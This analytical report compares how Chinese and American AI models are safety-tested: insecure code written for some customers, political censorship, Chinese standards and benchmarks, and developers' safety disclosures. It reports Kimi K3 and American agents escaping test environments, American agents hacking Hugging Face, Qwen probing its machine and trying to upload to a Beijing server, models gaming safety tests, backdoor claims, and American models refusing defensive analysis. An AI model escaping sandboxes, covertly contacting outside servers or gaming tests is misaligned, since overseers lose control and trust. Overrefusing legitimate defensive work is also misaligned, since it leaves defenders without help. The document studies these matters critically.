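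Kimi had a better overall score than Claude, so Chinese models do not always write worse code. The refusals also fit poorly with CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training caused the insecure code. If it did, MiniMax, which refused most often, should have shown a larger effect than Qwen3-Coder. However, four models are too few to reject the explanation, and one American model cannot represent American models in general.

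Booz Allen called its results a snapshot from a single experiment and said they did not show backdoors or deliberately inserted flaws. It still recommended that the US government block Chinese models by default in government and critical infrastructure. This could be a reasonable precaution, but the finding on Kimi suggests that testing each model would be more precise.

Hirundo, a company that removes unwanted behaviour from trained models, ran a stricter test on a version of Qwen3-Coder in October 2026. It had the model build the same small web service many times, changing only the customer's name, and attacked each working copy with ready-made exploits. Luria reports that apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Hirundo then retrained the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gap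 disappeared.

Counting only flaws that a real attack could exploit is clearly better than asking a reviewer whether code looks unsafe. But the 19% is a relative figure, and each group had only 190 apps. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time if 30% of the apps for the Chinese contractor were hackable, but well under 1% of the time if 70% were.

The retraining is the best evidence so far about cause, because Hirundo compared the same model before and after a change. But retraining can alter a model in many ways, so a useful control would be to retrain a second copy on an unrelated subject and see whether its gap also shrank. Hirundo did not test any American models. Booz Allen's trials included a Chinese persona, but nobody appears to have published results on whether American models write worse code for Chinese defence contractors.

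Luria describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either company made. He also compares Qwen3-Coder to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Whether the weakness is deliberate matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to accuse Alibaba of sabotage, though it may matter little to a customer, since the code is weaker either way.

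### Refusals, political content and language

The evidence of a national difference is much stronger for political content. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models for *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were also more restrictive in English, so the language of the question cannot explain the whole gap.

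Because the study covers several developers from each country, national origin is a more plausible explanation for its results than it would be in a comparison of two products. Testers also have less need to guess about intent because, as Help Net Security notes, Chinese law requires models, their outputs and their training data to reflect "Core Socialist Values". A developer that trains a model to avoid certain subjects is complying with a public rule, whereas no known rule requires models to write insecure code for Americans.

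The size of the measured political effect depends on the questions. Hirundo reported that 89.8% of one Qwen model's answers on politically sensitive topics were censored or followed the party line. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous Research, a Texas-based AI laboratory, found propaganda in 22% of a newer Qwen model's answers on its own test. The two tests used different models, questions and definitions, and a test made up entirely of the most sensitive subjects will produce a higher figure.

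Nous retrained its copy of Qwen and reported that propaganda fell to 1% of answers, about the same as in the Western models it tested. The retraining used about 53 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in the model's original training. Nous concluded that Qwen's political training was shallow and easy to remove. Anyone can presumably change an American open-weight model's political answers in the same way.

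Refusal rates and political slant can also move in opposite directions when the language changes. Willison (2024) described a test in which Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused the same questions over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but some of its replies were nationalist propaganda. A tester who counted only refusals would have judged the model more open in Chinese, while one who assessed the content of its answers might have concluded the opposite, as CAISI did with later models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Results in one language are therefore a poor guide to results in another, and Booz Allen has so far published only its English findings.

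Some published comparisons are too small to support any general claim. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* reported on an informal check by the technology site The Register, which found that Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude gave more nuanced answers than Qwen about whether Taiwan is a country. The result agrees with the larger studies but adds almost no evidence.

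Chinese models vary widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests, as opposed to political ones. In cybersecurity tests by the American firm Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, released in November 2026, refused no questions on safety grounds, while Alibaba's Qwen refused some. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reported the comparison in his newsletter AI Under Heaven.

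### Kimi K3 and the British test environment

Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported in 2026 that Kimi K3 had got out of a cyber-testing environment developed by UK AISI and reached information outside it. Frontier Security ran this test separately from the institutes' joint test of K3.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks. K3's behaviour was less serious in one respect. The American models had also hacked outside institutions, including Hugging Face, while K3 did not try to breach other companies' websites, according to *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

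Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, told Bloomberg that K3 lacked guardrails and was therefore "a very good hacking model". But K3's escape from its test environment is weak evidence that it lacks guardrails or is good at hacking. American models from companies that invest heavily in safeguards had also left their test environments, and the British and American institutes had found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. Singer's better argument is that K3 is open-weight, so no company can monitor its use.

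The researchers warned that other capable models with similar access could probably find the same way out, according to Business Standard, which carried Reuters' report. If so, the test environment was partly at fault. Running several American models in it would have helped to check this, but neither news report mentions such a comparison.

Both reports mentioned the American incidents, so a reader who read past the headline would not have thought the problem was uniquely Chinese. Neither treated K3's escape as evidence of a plan by Moonshot or Beijing. Business Standard added that the series of incidents had worried American lawmakers and intensified the US government's work on AI safety.

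Press coverage of an earlier American case was noticeably different. After an agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because leading American models had declined the task. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a wire report, presented this mainly as a sign that American safeguards were too restrictive for defenders and could drive customers to Chinese rivals, whereas coverage of K3 presented a lack of safeguards as the danger. Both concerns are legitimate, and one article is far too little evidence to show that journalists generally excuse American models.

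### A Security's test of DeepSeek and GLM

On 23 November 2026 the Israeli company A Security published a test in which two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five American ones at finding security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company built web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences. The company created these applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Each model powered A Security's own four-agent system and followed the same 100 leads in three runs.

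| Model | Planted flaws found per run | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | $9.54 |

The other American models came from OpenAI and xAI. The most expensive, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $31.85 per confirmed flaw, about 39 times as much as DeepSeek's model. Only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once over the three runs.

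Each test application contained 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12. DeepSeek's lead over GLM and Gemini was one flaw per run, which is too small to rank them reliably. The difference in cost is much larger, but the cost figures exclude parts of a full scan, such as discovery and reporting, and A Security used different pricing methods for different models.

The result is also limited because A Security tested no Anthropic models, although UK AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos line among the strongest at hacking. It is also unclear whether refusals lowered any of the American models' results. CNA reported in July that OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol protections designed to block cyber work. If those protections were on during A Security's test, Chinese models could win that test and lose the government institutes' unfiltered test without either result being wrong.

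DeepSeek's model also strayed from its instructions most often, reporting findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the others. An agent that moves into other systems is a problem for a company that wants only part of its network tested.

Another Booz Allen project shows how much the surrounding software matters. The company tested 18 American and Chinese models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap. A Security's ranking likewise applies to the models inside its own system, and another company's software might produce a different order.

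### The claim that Qwen contacted Alibaba servers

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere was testing the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security analysts' work (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but it then examined the machine and tried to send a short test string to the Beijing server. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

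The finding mattered because businesses often choose open-weight models to keep their data on their own computers. However, the string was placeholder text, and Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. It calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 such attempts.

When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. We can learn very little from that, because at a rate of one in 100,000, even 1,000 repeats would show nothing unusual 99% of the time. A tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

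Cohere therefore looked for a trigger by writing the beginning of a network command and letting the model complete it. With one addition to the command, the share of completions containing addresses on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred naturally, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. They were right that the 23% figure does not estimate how often Qwen contacts a suspicious server in ordinary use, but the experiment does show that the model readily produces such addresses once it starts writing that kind of command. Cohere maintained that the original upload attempt had happened without any such steering.

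Cohere said from the start that it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, but headlines were less careful. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* used "secretly" in its title, although the article included Cohere's doubt and identified Cohere as a competitor of Qwen. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* also called the test a "shock" in its headline, but the article reported that independent reviewers had found no evidence of a deliberate backdoor.

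The claim carried political weight because a week earlier the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Cohere asked governments in its post whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also covered models running on government computers. The Indian Express described the episode as part of an informal American strategy of encouraging scepticism about Chinese models. But Cohere is Canadian, and there is no sign that the US government was involved in its test.

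Other researchers quickly offered an innocent explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated tasks, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to do the same. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing the behaviour. One early sceptic examined the records and found strong evidence that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

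A planted backdoor normally works through a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a conditional instruction that an attacker trains into a model so that a particular phrase sets off a harmful action. On 27 October the security firm Zenity Labs reported finding no clear trigger for a related behavior, in which Qwen models contacted an Alibaba server in Singapore. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found that many of the Singapore requests involved hallucination. Colville reports that the companies that reproduced Cohere's findings all considered an accident more likely than a backdoor, though none ruled out a backdoor.

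That is a sensible reading of the evidence, because a spy would have little use for a placeholder string, an unpredictable trigger or invented addresses. But the model did examine the machine before the upload, and a short search could miss a well-hidden trigger. Even if the cause was an accident, the risk remains, because a request from a company's network can still reach an outside server. Companies can greatly reduce that risk by blocking outside connections that an agent does not need.

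The behaviour is also hard to tie to China. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen its own models take shortcuts in training and get creative about breaking out of test environments. A fair comparison would run American and Canadian open-weight models through the same very large number of calls and count their attempts to reach any server they were not asked to contact, including their own developers' servers. Even Colville's careful account of the revision includes a heading with the claim that open-weight models "Still Send Data Back Home".

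Alibaba had faced a similar question about an American product in July, when it reportedly blocked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in its offices over an alleged backdoor. Techzine's *A world turned upside down* traced the allegation to a Reddit post. According to the post, the tool secretly checked users' network settings and time zones against hidden lists, one of which reportedly included Chinese companies. If this description is accurate, someone wrote those lists deliberately, which would be stronger evidence of intent than in Qwen's case. But checking a user's location is very different from stealing data, and "backdoor" is a doubtful word for it.

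### Commercial interests

The companies appear to have paid for their own tests. Most had something to sell to readers who found the results alarming or impressive.

| Tester | Relevant business | American model in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Software that protects AI applications | Yes, five |
| CrowdStrike | Security software | Western open models, unnamed |
| Booz Allen (code test) | AI evaluation and government technology | Yes, one |
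| Hirundo | Removing unwanted behaviour from models | No |
| Frontier Security | Cybersecurity research | None reported |
| A Security | AI cybersecurity | Yes, five |
| Cohere | AI models that compete with Qwen | None reported |

Security companies can profit from fear of a model from any country. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that Booz Allen published its ranking of 18 models alongside a new product for misleading AI attackers. The main finding was that a leading American model could take over a network without human direction. A Security had reason to show that its system works well, and using a cheap Chinese model made the system look better. Incentives like these encourage dramatic results but do not consistently favour American models.

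Cohere's interest is more directly tied to national origin. It sells its models to governments and businesses as "sovereign AI". In May 2026 it released an open-weight model. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* described the model as a secure alternative at a time when open-source AI was becoming concentrated in China. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cohere's chief executive gave that warning in June. His argument applies to American suppliers too, but doubts about Qwen help Cohere in particular. Hirundo has a similar interest, since its article presents both a flaw in Qwen3-Coder and a retrained version that removes it.

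Cohere's decision to publish its records did more to settle what Qwen had done than any argument about the company's motives.

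## How Chinese institutions test AI models

Chinese government bodies, laboratories and independent researchers also test Chinese models for safety, and several have published unflattering results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models as medium or high risk. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tested models from both countries and found that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's consistently resisted jailbreaks. Neither organization has an obvious motive to disparage Chinese AI, so their findings are good evidence that some of the weaknesses reported by Western testers are real. Most official Chinese testing, however, checks whether a model's answers comply with Chinese law and policy, and it rarely includes American models.

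| Scheme | What counts as unsafe | Models named | Results public | American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standard for generative AI services | Answers that fall under any of 31 risks, mostly political, discriminatory or unlawful content | No | None found; companies send material to the regulator | No comparison |
| CAICT's benchmark | Depends on the test; for coding models, faulty code and help with cyber-attacks | Developers named, most scores anonymous | Partly | None in the coding test |
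| Industry ministry's newer benchmark | 31 risks in five categories | None yet | None yet | Unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports | Dangerous abilities, deception, manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concordia AI's monitoring | Risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | A very broad list, from cyber-attacks to threats to ideology | Tests no models | No results to publish | Not applicable |

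### The national standard

Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching it in China, according to the China Media Project, a research group. They prepare by following a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

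The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. Assessors then draw at least 1,000 questions at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks, which fall into five categories:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 400 |
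| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief or gender | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
| Answers unfit for sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors in medical or financial information | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so a company with the smallest permitted bank can choose the subjects of the other 870 questions.

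Assessors also test whether a model refuses too few or too many questions. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every question that mentions China.

The 90% rate applies to the model's original output, before any further processing. In that respect, the Chinese test is more like CAISI's test of DeepSeek's downloaded weights than a test of DeepSeek's app.

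An overall pass rate can hide a complete failure on one risk. Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. A model that gave harmful answers to all 20 would lose about one percentage point. The refusal test might not catch this, because its questions are only required to cover the 17 political and discrimination risks.

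None of the 31 risks specifically covers cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons, although some requests for help with them might count as promoting terrorism. An early technical document mentioned malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The drafters removed the reference before the draft standard and never restored it, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

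The standard also sets no pass rate for resisting jailbreaks. Companies must monitor for malicious inputs, but the refusal test covers questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content. A model could therefore meet the standard and still comply with most malicious requests when jailbroken. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with most such requests in CAISI's jailbreak test.

The standard is officially "recommended", but the newsletter reports that it is close to compulsory in practice because companies must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they register. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

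### Political content alongside other harms

Under the Chinese standard, an answer that harms the country's image and an answer that endangers someone's health each count as one failure. Combining the two is easier in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The standard also requires more questions about political risks than about most other risks, with at least 50 for each political risk, compared with 20 for a risk such as endangering health.

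The China Media Project argues that the standard puts the government's political security first. It examined sample questions that were marketed as a supplement to the standard and written with help from a body involved in drafting it. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counted as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratization counted as undermining national unity.

The group also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models offered only assurances about government policy. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also praised the government's work. One question is a very small test, but the answers are consistent with Pan and Xu's much larger study of political refusals.

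CAICT researchers wrote that foreign tests concentrate on malicious use and the most serious risks from advanced models, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. CAISI also tests political content, but it reported its results on party narratives separately from those on hijacking and jailbreaks. Readers can therefore ignore one result and use the others, which they can't do when a Chinese test gives only a single pass rate.

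This may explain part of the dispute. When China's Commerce Ministry said in October 2026 that Chinese companies provided "safe and reliable" services, it could have meant that the services met Chinese requirements. That would be consistent with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse. But the ministry cited no test, so this is only one possible reading.

### CAICT's tests and the industry ministry's new benchmark

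CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. For the 2026 round, it invited Chinese companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would award certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The categories include coding models, smartphones and automated security tools. Registration is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can choose not to take part.

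The coding test of 2025 is the most informative for comparison with Western work. CAICT tested 15 open models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. As AI Safety in China reports, CAICT found that:

- people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes;
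- models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks;
- they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

CAICT, a Chinese state institution, reached much the same conclusion as CAISI and Cisco about weak safeguards. It tested no American models, so its figures do not show whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones. The figures are also not directly comparable with CAISI's 94%, because CAICT used different requests and tested models built for coding.

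CAICT does not name the models behind most of its published scores. Readers know which companies made the 15 models but cannot match most scores to a model, so the results are of little help to a customer choosing between Alibaba and DeepSeek. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% when testers tried to induce them, but this figure means little without the starting rate.

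CAICT's wider priorities differ from those of the British and American institutes. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to the danger that a very advanced AI might escape human control, because it judged the harm severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had previously stressed the importance of these risks.

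In 2026 another research centre led by the industry ministry began building a separate benchmark. It will measure content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to a South China Morning Post report republished by BIIA, a business information association. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft, so the two lists are probably the same or very similar. The plan also includes automated stress tests and jailbreaks, which would fill an important gap in the standard. The centre said existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs and invited companies and experts to help build the benchmark.

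### The framework of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released the third edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework describes risks and countermeasures but does not score models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, wrote that the previous edition was not binding but could preview future standards and regulations.

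The new edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), pays much more attention to advanced AI than the national standard does. In the preface, the committee warns of automated, large-scale cyber-attacks, reports that AI models have begun to show signs of improving themselves, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control. Since a Chinese state committee shares these concerns, similar warnings from Western laboratories can hardly be just a way to hold China back. The committee still calls promoting AI innovation its first priority.

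The framework also covers both political and physical risks. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, it includes the catastrophic risks debated in the United States as well as threats to national ideology, damage to cultural diversity and "cognitive warfare". The framework also lists supply chain disruptions caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI.

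A supply cut could leave an AI system without replacement chips or support, but the entry also brings a trade dispute into a safety document. Chinese officials accuse Washington of "politicizing" technology when it does the same.

According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world. The article also notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

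### Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for many of the dangers missing from the national standard, and it names models from both countries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) reported on 18 models, of which nine were American, eight Chinese and one French. The lab used Inspect, a testing tool developed by Britain's AISI, for some of the work.

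The laboratory sorts results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for ordinary use with monitoring. Crossing a "yellow line" means the model needs stronger protections, and crossing a "red line" means its developer should suspend development or release.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
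| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model from any country crossed a red line. In its summary, the laboratory mainly contrasts reasoning models with other models, rather than Chinese models with American ones. It also notes that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber-attacks, persuasion and collusion.

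The 18 models included R1-0528, the version CAISI tested for both of its headline security figures. The laboratory's results are compatible with CAISI's because the two assessed different risks. The laboratory found that R1-0528's hacking abilities were not especially dangerous, while CAISI found that outsiders could easily hijack or jailbreak the model.

The laboratory published scores for general ability, which allow a more direct comparison with CAISI's. The table shows R1-0528 and the highest-scoring American model in the laboratory's selection:

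| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 82.9 (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.6 | 95.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 86.7 | 86.7 (o4-mini) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 69.7 | 77.8 (o4-mini) |
| GAIA (tasks that require tools) | 50.3 | 61.2 (o4-mini) |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 47.9 | 62.9 (o4-mini) |

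As in CAISI's evaluation, the gap is small in general knowledge and much larger in practical tasks. But DeepSeek is level or ahead on three of these six benchmarks, while in CAISI's published scores the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight. The choice of rivals may partly explain the difference. The laboratory did not test Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which produced most of CAISI's highest scores. Even without bad faith, a Chinese tester's choice of rivals can favor a Chinese model, just as CAISI's use of several American companies' best scores favored the American side.

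In February 2026 the laboratory updated five of its seven risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covered eight Chinese and five American models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None was from DeepSeek.

The researchers found that general reasoning ability correlated closely with success at hacking exercises. Models solved easy and moderately difficult exercises but consistently failed those that required extended planning. The finding about planning was outdated within months, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in tests by Britain's AISI.

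Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on data of which only 1–5% was flawed became dishonest about unrelated subjects as well. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection when AI agents built up their own memory and tools. The team had more success against manipulation with a new training method, which made models up to 62% less likely to change their opinions under persuasion.

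Other Chinese groups work on similar dangers. In February 2026, researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released *ForesightSafety Bench*, a benchmark for the risks of advanced AI (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness has risen in Chinese models, as it has in American ones.

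### Concordia AI's comparisons

Concordia AI provides the most useful Chinese comparison of safeguards. In late 2025 it launched a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform scores each model's capabilities and safety, then combines the two scores into a risk index. The results for the third quarter of 2025 appear in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*.

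Concordia measured resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, using 31 attack methods. A higher score means stronger safeguards. About 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 in every test.

The direction of these results agrees with CAISI's, since the American models in its 2025 evaluation all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But American models varied, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were less consistent than GPT and Claude. If CAISI had used Gemini and Grok as its American reference, it might well have measured a smaller gap.

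Concordia's gap also looks much smaller than CAISI's difference of 94% to 8%, and much of this could be due to how each tester combined attacks. Suppose a model resists 30 attack methods 80% of the time and a 31st only 6% of the time. Its average resistance over all 31 methods is about 78%, but a tester who used only the most effective method would report that the model complied with 94% of requests. The average measures the model's general resistance, but a determined attacker could achieve something closer to the 94%.

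The trends in the risk index also cut across nationality:

| Model family | Developer's country | Trend over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | United States | Consistently low risk |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall, in cyber, biological and chemical risk |
| Hunyuan (Tencent) | China | Steep rise in biological risk |
| Grok (xAI) | United States | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |

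This evidence indicates that some Chinese models are not becoming more dangerous, but that some are less safe than the best American ones.

Concordia found that open-weight and closed models had similar overall safety scores, but open-weight models did notably worse on biological risks. GLM-5.2's weak result on biological questions in CAISI's later test fits this pattern. Some closed models also had weak biological safeguards. On one benchmark of harmful biological requests, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused less than 20%.

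According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends are industry-wide, and the headlines do not compare China with the United States.

### DeepSeek's own tests

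DeepSeek's researchers included safety tests in their paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported greater safety when DeepSeek's risk-control system was also running.

This largely agrees with Cisco's test, in which GPT-4o did only somewhat better than R1. GPT-4o was an old model by then and a weak standard of comparison. The paper and CAISI's evaluation, published the same month, could give such different impressions because CAISI tested the downloaded weights without the risk-control system.

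Chinese researchers continued to find problems with R1. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content risk. A user who read only the final answer might miss this content. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that some inputs made the model reason endlessly. Ant and Peking University have little reason to help Washington, and neither result depends on American measurements.

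### State direction, secrecy and industry involvement

The CAC guided the framework, and the industry ministry oversees CAICT. Either agency could presumably discourage a report that embarrassed a leading Chinese company, so a lack of unfavorable findings is weak evidence of safety. Unfavorable findings, such as CAICT's ratings of the coding models, are more informative.

Secrecy is a more serious weakness. Under the national standard, companies write their own questions, and outsiders can't see how difficult the questions are. CAISI's hijacking tests are also private, but CAISI publishes scores for named Chinese models. The Chinese standard produces no comparable public record, so outsiders can't use it to show that CAISI was wrong about DeepSeek.

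DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and MiniMax also helped draft the national standard that they must follow. Developers know better than most regulators what a test can measure, and Western testers work with industry too. Scale AI, for example, developed a chemistry benchmark with the American institute. But companies that help set a 90% pass rate have an interest in choosing a rate they can meet.

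Concordia AI describes itself as independent, and its results are more open than those of the state bodies, but it has worked with organizations whose models or reports it discusses. It helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write the framework behind the laboratory's tests, so the two are not fully independent sources. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of the contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.ai, the developer of GLM. This relationship would give Concordia a reason to be lenient towards Chinese developers, which makes its finding in favour of GPT and Claude more credible.

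## What developers publish about their own safety tests

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results for the models they release. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported finding such results for 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies, or 3.6%. The figure measures disclosure rather than safety, since a company can test a model thoroughly without publishing the results, and a model with a long published report can still be dangerous.

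### The SemiAnalysis count

The count covers releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, which carried a Reuters report, gives the main figures:

| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
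| Safety result published for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety that was too general to count.

According to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48, SemiAnalysis recorded when each model appeared, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (developers' summaries of their models), launch notes and technical reports. It counted only documents that gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it.

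In a general document on its models and training methods, DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and admits that it cannot fully prevent false answers. These statements do not include results for any particular model.

SemiAnalysis warned that failing to find a result in the documents it searched does not prove that nobody ran a test. It also warned against using the companies' shares to rank their safety, because the companies name and count versions differently.

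The Reuters journalist Eduardo Baptista passed on the first warning, that the count covers public disclosure and not internal testing, near the top of *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a French version of his report. The Russian business news agency Prime dropped this distinction in the headline of *Reuters* (2026), writing that Chinese companies "hide the truth" about the safety of their models. To hide the truth, a company would have to know of a problem and conceal it, and SemiAnalysis reported no evidence of that.

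### How variants lower the share

SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. Suppose Company A releases an open-weight flagship and nine variants, such as smaller models and versions specialised for coding, but tests only the flagship and publishes the results. Company B offers one model through its own online service and publishes results from the same tests.

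| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 | 1 |
| Releases with a published result | 1 | 1 |
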